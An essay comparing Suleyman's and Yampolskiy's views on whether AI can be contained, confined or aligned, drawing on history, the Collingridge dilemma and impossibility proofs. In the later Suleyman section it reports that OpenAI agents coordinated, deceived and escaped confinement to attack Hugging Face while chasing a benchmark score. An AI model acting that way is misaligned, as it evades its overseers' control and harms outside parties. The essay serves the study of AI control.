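# Can AI be kept under control? The containment debate between AI safety researchers and AI company leaders

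## What the two sides mean by controlling AI

Specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether people can keep the technology under control as it grows more capable. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, thinks people have to find a way. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an extract from the book *The Coming Wave*, he wrote that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible" but "must be possible". By containment he means a society's ability to monitor, limit and if necessary stop a technology. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

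Suleyman came to AI from social work and politics. He left Oxford in 2001 to found a helpline for young Muslims and later worked as a human rights officer in London, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Everyone will have their own AI soon*. He co-founded the AI lab DeepMind in 2010, four years before Google bought it, and the start-up Inflection AI in 2022. Microsoft hired him in March 2024, as Roland Berger's *AI and society* records, and he now leads the company's superintelligence team. He is therefore building the kind of system he says society must be able to stop. He has the power to halt that project, but he also has a commercial interest in concluding that it can safely continue.

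Yampolskiy, an AI safety theorist, complains that researchers spend money and effort on controlling superintelligence without first showing that it can be controlled. As an academic, he is free to conclude that companies should not build it at all, but he has no say in whether they do.

Yampolskiy's paper came out three years before Suleyman's book, and neither man was answering the other. The paper concerns one kind of machine, while the book covers a wave of technologies that includes synthetic biology. Yampolskiy has debated the matter with someone from the industry, in Into the Impossible's *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, but Mostaque founded a different company, the image-generation firm Stability AI. The contrast between Suleyman and Yampolskiy therefore has to come from their separate writings and interviews.

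Neither man speaks for his whole profession. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). Someone could accept that forecast and still believe that control is possible in principle. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that anyone who declares safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design of mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem has a solution and that nobody will find it in time.

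Company leaders also disagree with one another. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reports Suleyman's claim that the way Anthropic trains its Claude models could make AI impossible to control. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the risks will never be zero and thinks that good choices can make them very small. It also quotes Suleyman's blunter rule from late 2026, "if we can't align it we should not build it", and describes a proposal from OpenAI's leaders to limit how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

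Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reports that only 19% of 213 AI experts surveyed in 2023 were confident that people would stay in control of AI. The figure is hard to interpret because an expert can lack confidence in human control and still think it more likely than not. The respondents may also have understood "control" quite differently.

### Containment, confinement and alignment

Writers on AI use "control" to mean at least three things, and much of the argument about whether it is possible depends on which one they mean.

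Containment is the broadest term. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), Suleyman defined it as people always being able to "slow down or potentially even completely stop any technology", at any stage of its development. The means are legal and social as well as technical. He compares containment to guardrails rather than a magic box that seals a technology away. He gives civil aviation as one example of success, and Axios quotes him crediting "an extremely strict licensing regime" for the safety of aircraft. Aircraft still crash occasionally, so containment in this sense allows for some failures, provided that society can respond to them.

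Confinement means keeping a single running AI system inside a defined computing environment, such as a server with no internet connection. Some writers call this boxing and others call it containment, which causes a lot of confusion. Yampolskiy groups it with off switches and tripwires as capability control, meaning limits on what a system can do.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend. Yampolskiy classes it as motivational control because it works on the system's dispositions. He quotes a formal definition by the researcher Worley: a system is aligned with a person over a set of options if, whenever the person ranks one option at least as high as another, the system does too. The definition is exact but hard to apply to humanity as a whole, which may have no consistent ranking for a system to match.

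A society can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose a company trains a model to diagnose disease, gives it the aims doctors wanted, and runs it on an isolated server. Then an employee copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and posts them online. Thousands of strangers download the model, some retrain it for other purposes, and no authority can recall the copies. Containment has failed, even though the original system was aligned and confined.

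Confinement can also fail while containment survives. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief* that in 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions itself. Agents that break into an outsider's computers have escaped confinement, but containment can survive as long as the company or a government can still switch them off and forbid the next run.

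A company can work on confinement and alignment by itself, but it cannot contain a technology that its rivals are also building. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, for example, bars only Microsoft's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. Even if the code works perfectly and keeps Microsoft's models under the company's command, other developers can ignore it.

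The two positions overlap less than they first seem to, because Suleyman writes mostly about containment, while Yampolskiy writes mostly about confinement and alignment, and about the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy grants that people can control simpler systems. He considers a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable, since its makers can check every line of it. His idea of control also doesn't require a machine to obey every order to the letter. Orders can be ambiguous or contradict each other, so he thinks a safe system would have to act more like an ideal adviser.

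The division does not hold completely. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asked how anyone could "contain (secure and control)", let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Here "contain" comes closer to meaning the control of one system. But he also said that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to share in the work and continue it "in perpetuity". A month later he told Bloomberg that containment and alignment were both "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

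Both men could therefore be right. If nobody can confine or align a superintelligence, a society might still contain the technology by making sure that nobody builds one. Suleyman's 2026 rule, combined with Yampolskiy's premise, also implies that nobody should build one. The two men disagree about whether people could build a superintelligence and then keep control of it. Popular versions of the argument tend to miss the difference between controlling a superintelligence and preventing anyone from building it. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece that adopts Yampolskiy's case, treats "the control problem" and "the alignment problem" as two names for one thing and declares that it has no solution. Even if alignment has no solution, governments might still be able to stop people from building a superintelligence.

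Yudkowsky also distinguished two uses of the word "impossible", in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes. In the stronger sense, a proof from stated assumptions rules something out. In the weaker sense, the speaker just can't see any way to do it. Yampolskiy aims to show that control is impossible in the stronger sense, with mathematical proofs where he can get them. Suleyman uses the weaker sense when he says containment is "not, on the face of it, possible". His claim that it "must be possible" describes what is at stake and gives no evidence that containment will work.

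The two sides also disagree about how successful control has to be. An aviation regulator can learn from a crash and write a better rule. But Yampolskiy thinks that when humanity's survival is at risk "there is no such thing as partial safety", so making AI safer is not enough.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Suleyman's definition requires that people be able to stop a technology at any point in its life. The British academic David Collingridge had earlier argued that societies are bad at this. Scholars of technology call his argument the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

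Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that people seldom know what harm a technology will do while they can still easily change it. When a technology is new, few people depend on it and governments can easily alter its course, but nobody yet knows what it will do. Once it has spread, the harms are clear, but change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted by the writer Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

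A technology becomes harder to change as it matures because other parts of the economy come to rely on it, firms that hold back lose ground to competitors, and replacements take years to plan and build. Its scale also makes mistakes hard to undo. Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would help much, because too many unknown factors shape how a technology develops. He recommended favoring decisions that people can later reverse or correct. Genus and Stirling revisited this idea in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, in light of current concerns about accountability in research and innovation.

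Suleyman's remarks follow the two halves of the dilemma quite closely. In 2023 he told Axios that he saw no "real harm at this stage" from AI, but would rather act too early and slow some innovation than act too late. Three years later, in the interview with Herrera, he said that models that had struggled to produce one coherent sentence a few years earlier could now write flawless code and breach computer systems. The harms had become easier to see, but the industry had also come under what Suleyman called "immense competitive pressure", one of the things that Collingridge said make change hard.

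Suleyman's containment is therefore close to Collingridge's remedy, since both mean keeping the power to change course. Yampolskiy's worst case is harsher than Collingridge's dilemma, in which late correction is very expensive but still possible. Yampolskiy writes that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems and only one at the hardest. If so, a society that waits for superintelligence to cause harm before acting will have no later chance to correct its mistake.

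### Five questions for comparing technologies

Governments have met the dilemma before, with nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and encryption software, and they are meeting it now with AI chips. Five questions allow a comparison of these cases:

1. What must people control: a material, a machine, a file or a skill?
2. How many parties can make it?
3. Can anyone see a breach in time?
4. What do those who hold back give up?
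5. Does the thing act by itself?

All but the one about breaches have counterparts in a checklist that Suleyman offers for judging how hard a technology is to contain.

What guards and inspectors can do to contain a technology depends on its physical form. Guards can lock up a material and weigh it. A machine has a maker and a location, and usually needs spare parts. A file is far harder to contain because anyone with access can easily copy it, and the owner may never notice. A skill goes wherever the skilled person goes. Suleyman thinks containment gets harder as a technology moves "away from atoms toward bits". AI complicates containment because it takes several of these forms at once. Its chips are machines, its trained models are files, and the knowledge of how to train them is a skill.

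The number of possible AI makers matters because each one must accept any limit or be made to follow it. Suleyman points out that transistors became cheap while fighter jets did not, so many more people can pose a threat that needs only basic computing. But few have the specialised materials, machines and knowledge needed to make advanced chips, and he thinks this helps containment in the near term.

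Even a small group of makers can cheat, so it matters whether anyone would notice. Verification means checking that the parties to a rule are keeping it, and it has to detect violations while there is still time to act. Discovering a secret weapons plant ten years before it is finished is far more useful than discovering it the week after. The methods for verifying rules on AI are still unsettled. Herrera noted in September 2026 that it was unclear how anyone would monitor the parties to a pause in development. Suleyman wants companies to tell responsible third parties how capable their models are, but he conceded that they had yet to identify a neutral evaluator or define what it would do.

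Restraint is easier when a technology has a good substitute. Suleyman gives the example of CFCs, refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments could agree to ban them partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. He says something similar of chemical weapons, which have limited advantages and many drawbacks. A lead in AI promises large economic and military gains, so a state or company that holds back loses much more, and loses it to rivals that don't.

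AI differs most from the older cases in its autonomy. Enriched uranium stays where people put it. An engineered virus can spread and mutate without help, but it does not form plans or look for a way past the people guarding it. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and Suleyman accepts that the less a technology needs human intervention, the greater the chance of losing control of it. There is plenty of historical evidence on the first four questions, which concern the people who hold a technology, but much less on Yampolskiy's claim about a technology more capable than the people trying to control it.

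## Mustafa Suleyman's argument that containment must be possible

Suleyman sets out his case in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with the journalist Michael Bhaskar. He argues that powerful technologies have nearly always spread, that AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) will be even harder to hold back, and that people must hold them back anyway. The book ends with ten proposals for doing so. Some of its historical claims are doubtful, which weakens his case for pessimism more than it weakens his proposals.

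### From waves to incentives

Suleyman begins by claiming that technologies come in waves. According to Brad Worley's review *The Coming Wave* for Air University Press, Suleyman counts 24 general-purpose technologies (those with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity) that have spread across the world, and thinks the 25th is now arriving. Suleyman told Marketplace in an interview that everything from the hand axe to steam power had become cheaper and easier to use until everybody had access to it, and wondered whether this was "some kind of law of technology".

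The list of 24 technologies doesn't show how often restraint works, because a technology is only called "general-purpose" once it has spread widely. The list therefore leaves out anything that people restricted, abandoned or never built. In *AI's Wave*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) add that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic.

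Suleyman then argues that inventors quickly lose control of what they invent. *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), an extract from the book, gives several examples. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most people wanted to play music on it. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives only for mines and railways. Early motorists thought cars would be good for the environment because they would clear the streets of horse dung. Suleyman calls the harms that inventors fail to foresee "revenge effects", and concludes that good intentions at the start are not enough and that society also needs the power to step in later.

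Using that power is difficult because so many parties gain from developing AI further. Governments want to lead in AI for pride and security, companies want the profits, and researchers are used to publishing openly. Suleyman wrote in the 2023 extract that "advantage and control point in opposing directions". He thinks regulation is necessary but can't overcome these incentives on its own. China, for instance, regulates civilian AI more closely than Western countries do, but Western defence officials told him that China accepts no real limits on AI for national security.

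Suleyman applied the same reasoning to his own company, Inflection AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), Rob Wiblin asked him whether the company was speeding up the race he wanted to slow. Suleyman answered that other developers would build such models whether or not he took part. A reader replied below the interview that a chief executive who really wanted to minimise the risk would at least try to get the four or five leading companies to slow down together. The objection seems fair to me as of 2023, since Suleyman described a coordination problem without saying that he had tried to solve it.

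### Four features that make this wave harder to contain

Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology differ from earlier technologies in four ways, which he calls asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a small group can have an effect far greater than its size would suggest. Suleyman's example comes from the start of the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave*, a study guide, a group of programmers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fitted drones with small explosives, destroyed vehicles and a supply base, and forced Russian troops to retreat. Asymmetry can also favour attackers. *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, a set of reader's notes on the book, points out that a single engineered pathogen could start a pandemic.

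Hyper-evolution means that a technology improves through trial and revision so quickly that regulators struggle to keep up. Suleyman expects this in drug development and materials design as more of the work moves from the laboratory to the computer.

An omni-use technology serves almost any purpose. A government can ban nuclear weapons without giving up much else because they have one use, but computers have so many uses that a rule against the dangerous ones tends to interfere with the harmless ones.

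Autonomy means a technology can act without a person directing each step. In 2023 Suleyman proposed testing for it by giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within a few months. The system would have to research a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and market the product, with little human help.

Of these features, only autonomy is really new. Printing and electricity also had many uses, and governments have long worried about small groups with cheap weapons. Suleyman's case relies more on AI than on biology. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing the book for National Defense University Press, say he has sound authority in both fields, but Worley found no detailed discussion of synthetic biology.

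### Catastrophe or surveillance

Suleyman fears that failed containment could lead to disasters such as terrorist attacks with swarms of autonomous drones or the escape of a lethal pathogen from a laboratory. But governments could also go too far in trying to prevent such disasters. They might put everyone under surveillance, and some could become "techno-dictatorships" (quoted in SuperSummary) with more power than any totalitarian state of the past. Suleyman also rejects giving up the technology, because he thinks that "without its fruits we are exposed and precarious".

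Containment would require more surveillance if more people could build dangerous systems. Suleyman told Marketplace in 2023 that only 20 organisations could train the most powerful models, but that 200 million people might be able to within a decade. A government could inspect 20 organisations without creating a police state, but checking on 200 million people would require something much closer to the surveillance he fears. The dilemma therefore gets worse as training gets cheaper, which is probably his best argument for acting early.

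### Ottoman printing and Japanese guns

Suleyman supports his pessimism with stories of rulers who failed to stop a technology. According to SuperSummary's guide, he writes that Elizabeth I tried to hold back knitting machines that threatened the guilds, and that the Ottoman Empire tried to ban the printing press, but Istanbul got its first sanctioned press three hundred years later. Nuclear weapons are the one success he recognises, according to the guide, and only a partial one. This standard is stricter than his own definition of containment, which includes licensing and phasing out. Elsewhere he counts aviation as a success and notes that governments managed to ban CFCs.

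The Ottoman ban on printing probably never happened. Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traced the story that two sultans had outlawed printing to a rumour in early modern Europe. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted the story, and twentieth-century historians made it the standard account. Schwartz concluded that the surviving sources do not support it (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). In her view, European scholars were looking for an explanation of why Ottomans did not print, and a ban fit their view of the Ottomans as inadequate.

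The history of Ottoman presses also fits badly with a story of prohibition. Jewish printers were producing books in Istanbul by 1493 and in Salonica by 1512. Ayalon writes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that when Sultan Ahmed III approved a Turkish press in 1727, his decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would "become numerous". But according to Ayalon, printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the following century. If the sultan's enthusiasm made so little difference, weak demand probably explains the delay better than any law.

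This removes one of Suleyman's examples of a failed ban. Even if the ban had been real, it would be an odd example of failure, because it would have delayed a major technology by nearly three centuries. One of his own ten steps is to buy time, and he would presumably welcome even a fraction of that delay.

Firearms in Tokugawa Japan are weaker evidence that a technology can be contained than they first appear. Japanese armies took up guns eagerly in the sixteenth century. The American essayist Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then went back to the sword for more than two hundred years, which would make it a rare case of a society abandoning an advanced weapon. Historians of Japan dispute this. Although the shogunate restricted guns, it and the regional lords kept stocks of them, and the historian David Howell has shown that farmers commonly used guns to protect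 their crops from animals. Armies needed fewer guns mainly because the wars had ended.

Perrin's version would offer little comfort about AI anyway. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy observes that the shogunate cut Japan off from most of the world for 214 years, making it about as close to an enclosed system as a complex society gets. Governments considering limits on AI have to worry constantly about foreign rivals, who are much less of a concern for a government giving up a weapon in such isolation.

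### The ten steps

The book's last chapter sets out ten steps towards containment. The table combines accounts of these steps by Mitcham and Fuchs and by 80,000 Hours, and adds what would have to bring about each one.

| Step | What Suleyman asks for | What would bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety research | An "Apollo program" for AI and biological safety | Money |
| 2. Audits | Checks on what models can do and whether safeguards work | Laws that require access and reporting |
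| 3. Choke points | Slower development, to buy time | Export controls on hardware |
| 4. Makers | Critics who help to build AI | Career choices and hiring |
| 5. Businesses | Companies that pursue more than profit | Company charters, in part |
| 6. Governments | States that build technology and set standards | Budgets, hiring and legislation |
| 7. Treaties | International limits on the most dangerous capabilities | Negotiation and verification |
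| 8. Culture | Laboratories that admit when something is not working | Persuasion |
| 9. Movements | A public that demands control | Persuasion |
| 10. Coherence | Measures that reinforce one another | Success with the other nine |

It is clearest how audits and choke points would work. Suleyman told Wiblin that the law should require companies to report the size of their latest models and set rules on harmful capabilities, such as coaching people to make biological weapons. A regulator can demand that information and penalise a company that withholds it. Export controls work because few firms can make advanced chips, although Suleyman expects them to slow the wave only "for some period of time and in some areas".

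Money can pay for safety research and for government experts, but it can't guarantee that the researchers will find an answer. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt the comparison with Apollo for this reason. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty, and think AI safety is more like the problem of poverty.

Company charters are a weaker mechanism. In 2023 Suleyman told Axios that he and his peers had set up public benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a social purpose as well as profit. The next year he left one of them, Inflection, for Microsoft, an ordinary listed company. A treaty would need verification that nobody has yet agreed on, and the steps on culture and public movements are hopes. Suleyman partly admits this in the book, writing that there is "no functional 'we'" to fix the problems of technology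 and proposing to build one.

Incentives make containment look impossible to Suleyman, but the steps with good mechanisms are mostly ways to inspect or delay AI. The steps that might change the incentives, such as treaties, corporate purpose and public pressure, depend much more on hope.

Worley calls most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost. That is too sweeping, since seven companies had already agreed in July 2023, though only voluntarily, to some testing of their models. Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic", but they acknowledge that lawmakers in Europe and the United States had begun to act on the steps about governments and treaties.

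### Does the book contradict itself?

The book opens with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", and its last two chapters are "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment". Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that Suleyman spends three-quarters of the book defending the pessimistic claim. Worley complains that Suleyman undermines his call to action by stressing how often containment has failed. When Marketplace asked Suleyman whether he was arguing for containment while calling it more or less impossible, he replied, "Yes, exactly." In the book he defends the contradiction as "the most honest assessment of where we are".

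Suleyman concedes more than he needs to. He claims that containment looks impossible under present incentives, which is consistent with proposing to change those incentives. This claim and his proposals conflict only if the spread of technology is a law, because then his ten steps would fail too. The historical record does not establish such a law, so the historians who undermine Suleyman's evidence also make his proposals look less hopeless.

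Suleyman still needs a positive reason to think containment can work. He gave one to Axios in 2023, saying that people could keep control of AI because it runs on chips and fibre-optic cables, and that even a freely available model sits on an internet that is "quite a well-policed environment". The point about chips is serious, but the point about the internet is harder to reconcile with what he told Wiblin about stopping the open release of powerful future models. Someone had compared that to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands, and Suleyman called the comparison "absolutely spot on".

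Mitcham and Fuchs also wonder whether Suleyman suffers from what he calls pessimism aversion, the tendency to look away from frightening possibilities. In a passage reposted by Principus, he describes people who nod along with warnings about technology and then do nothing, trusting that "we'll manage". Suleyman can't fairly be accused of doing nothing, but the reviewers have a point that he seems more confident that the ten steps are worth taking than that anyone will take them.

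### How his position has changed since 2023

When the book came out, Suleyman worried mainly about people misusing AI. He told Wiblin that AI systems with agendas of their own would not be a problem for the next few years, but might become a problem in eight, ten or twelve years. He thought the "obsession with superintelligence" had put policymakers off, and he dismissed the idea of a model escaping and deceiving people as anthropomorphism. He also said he would step back from autonomy and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own code, when that became necessary.

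Some readers found this complacent. *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI?*, a survey of his statements on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged that Inflection planned for misaligned AI much less well than Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, and seemed to have no safety plan. It also noted that he had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so he did not dismiss the danger altogether.

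By November 2025 Suleyman was building superintelligence himself. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had previously limited what he could develop. In his essay that month, Suleyman proposed a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people, works within limits on its autonomy and tends to specialise in one field. His main example was medical diagnosis, where a Microsoft system had solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. He argued that such specialised systems would be easier to contain and align than one designed to outdo people at everything. Yampolskiy also prefers narrow AI.

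The boundary between specialised and general-purpose AI is unclear, though. The diagnostic system is an orchestrator, a program that directs other AI models, so a specialised product can still depend on general-purpose AI. In his essay, Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that will help them learn, work and cope with daily life, which covers a broad range of tasks. He admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and Microsoft can't solve that problem by restraining itself.

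In the essay, he admits that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer" to how people could guarantee that such a system is safe. On the same day, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quoted him as saying of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". His 2023 promise to step back from RSI was conditional, so he did not strictly break it, but he was now pursuing a technique he had described two years earlier as taking people out of the loop.

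The humanist label may also have a commercial motive. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* points out that Microsoft's business customers want AI that automates complex tasks under human control, and are not asking for superintelligence. The writer still thinks Suleyman's concern about safety is genuine. The two motives are compatible while customers want controllable systems, but would conflict if less controllable ones sold better.

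Over the next two months, Suleyman emphasized limits more. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. In January 2026 he argued in a post on X that containment must come before alignment, because alignment without it amounts to "asking nicely", according to *Microsoft AI CEO*. By containment he meant limits on what a particular system can do, which is closer to confinement. This order makes sense if a developer might fail to notice that a system's aims are wrong, because restricting its access would still limit the damage. But restrictions become less reliable as systems become more capable, and he had just admitted that nobody knew how to guarantee them for superintelligence.

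In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, published in September 2026, Suleyman (2026) criticised the constitution that Anthropic, a competitor, uses to train Claude. The constitution describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model. In it, Anthropic says that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, and that the question deserves caution. Suleyman fears losing control of Claude because he thinks a system trained on such ideas will act as though it is entitled to freedoms and protections.

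He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning. He argues that if a company trains a model to express uncertainty about its own moral status, the model's expressions of uncertainty are no evidence that it has moral status. This is a good point, but it applies equally to a model trained to deny having feelings, whose denials would not be evidence either. He adds that consciousness probably depends on living bodies, but concedes that the science is unsettled. His worry about control requires only that training makes a model behave as if it had interests to defend, whether or not it is conscious.

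His evidence for that is weaker. He asks readers to imagine that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also believed that people were unfairly imprisoning them. That belief might well have made them more dangerous, but the agents coordinated, deceived and broke out in pursuit of a benchmark score, and his account does not trace any of this to a belief in their own rights. A company could follow his advice completely and still face the same kind of escape. The example also shows how much his position had changed since 2023.

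Suleyman's warning came as leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies were echoing Anthropic's call to slow AI development, Holmes notes in *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* In November he talked with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published in Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review. The two had earlier debated for The Economist how people can control AI and whether it could ever have agency. This time they discussed whether much greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. The answer matters for his ten steps because an auditor who can't understand what a system is doing will struggle to say whether its safeguards work.

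## Roman Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Suleyman admits that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody ever will. In his 2020 paper, he concluded that engineers will fail to find a controllable superintelligence because no such design exists. He said in an April 2026 interview, "You cannot indefinitely control something smarter than you" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

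Yampolskiy argues that people cannot control a general superintelligence permanently, though he allows that they might control one for a while. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said permanent control would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. It would have to work without failing once while the AI improved itself, dealt with malicious people and was attacked by hackers. He is well known for putting the odds of human extinction from AI above 99%. In the same interview, he explained that the figure is his way of expressing this impossibility and applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence.

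In the central section of his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy tries to show that nobody can have both safety and control with 100% certainty. He concludes with a much stronger claim, that superintelligence "is uncontrollable to begin with". The first claim is much easier to accept, since engineers can't be 100% certain that a bridge is safe either. To support the stronger claim, Yampolskiy argues that every safety measure eventually fails and that a single failure could leave no chance to recover. But the size of a disaster doesn't affect how likely it is. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told Scientific American contributor Tamlyn Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that safeguards should be judged by whether they are good enough.

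Yampolskiy has not always held that control is impossible. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, but if control were impossible, the chance would be zero.

### Explaining, predicting and verifying

Yampolskiy thinks that to control an AI system, people must be able to explain how it reaches its decisions, predict what it will do, and verify that it will remain safe. He argues that they could not fully do any of these with a superintelligence.

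He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving an explanation that is both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. In the April interview, he said programmers can't just write human survival into an AI system's code, as people often assume, because developers don't write that kind of code. They train a model on data and then study the result, as biologists might study an unfamiliar animal. A trained neural network is a vast grid of numbers, and finding that one of them responds to faces reveals little about how the whole network makes decisions.

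Yampolskiy also argues that because a human mind has a finite number of possible states, a mind with many more states must contain something that no person can fully understand. But the same reasoning would suggest that people cannot control a large data centre, which may well have more possible states than a brain. Operators can manage a data centre while ignoring nearly all of its states because they know which details matter. Researchers know much less about which details of a large neural network matter for safety, so Yampolskiy's argument about training is stronger than this one.

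Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could accurately predict every decision, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He gives the example of chess, where a weak player can predict that a much stronger opponent will win but can't predict the moves.

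Safety only requires developers to rule out dangerous decisions, though, not to predict every decision. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but it won't empty a bank account because it can only output chess moves. An agent with internet access is harder to limit because its permitted actions include most of what a person can do with a computer. The proof therefore matters less than how much the developer allows the system to do.

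Verification here means checking that software behaves as intended, a narrower sense than in a treaty. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that a program for booking flights is easy to test because testers can list the possible mistakes, such as a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody could write such a list for a system that invents new physics. His paper quotes a similar remark by another researcher, Klein, that nobody can verify beforehand that a system is safe if it can do something truly unexpected.

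Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, gives a more formal version of the problem, in which an AI system called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. Its task is to design a more powerful successor, and to approve the design, it would have to prove that the successor's reasoning is reliable. This is a serious obstacle because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, let alone that of a stronger one. People could still check a weaker system with a stronger set of axioms, but they would then have to trust the stronger set.

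### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The passenger's literal words |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | The passenger's words, plus common sense |
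| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, guessing that the passenger needs a toilet | The car's model of what the passenger intends |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without any order, because the passenger could use a workout | The car's view of what is good for the passenger |

Further down the table, the passenger is less likely to die because of a badly worded order but has less say in where the car goes. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have safety or control but cannot be guaranteed both.

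He argues that explicit control is impossible as well as dangerous. If someone orders an AI system to "Disobey!", it violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. He models this on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." But the paradox seems to reveal a fault in the order more than a loss of control. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such proofs, defines control as one system's ability to get the outcomes it desires by influencing another. Someone who says "Disobey!" has not specified an outcome, so the machine can't be keeping them from one. A well-designed system could report that the order makes no sense and wait for another.

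His case against delegated control is better. His example is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown wiser together. Yampolskiy points out that these improved people might have values that nobody alive today would accept. The AI would then be serving imagined people against the wishes of the people who built it. He compares the best outcome to being a baby whose parents look after it very well but make all the decisions.

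Developers want implicit or aligned control, and Yampolskiy's argument is weakest for these two kinds. He describes them as compromises between the two extremes, each giving up some safety or some control, but offers no separate proof that they must fail. A passenger who tells a car to stop loses very little if the car waits until it reaches the shoulder. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts his four categories, renames aligned control "intention-based" control, and defines loss of control as the failure of either implicit or intention-based control. It leaves out the extremes because both have serious problems. Under that definition, whether people lose control depends on how AI systems behave in practice, and the "Disobey!" paradox has no bearing on it.

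### The halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) looked for a stricter proof. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, they argued that no program could reliably tell whether a superintelligence will harm people. They use "contained" to mean a form of confinement in which a control program predicts what the system will do and keeps it from doing harm. Their proof has no bearing on whether a society can stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

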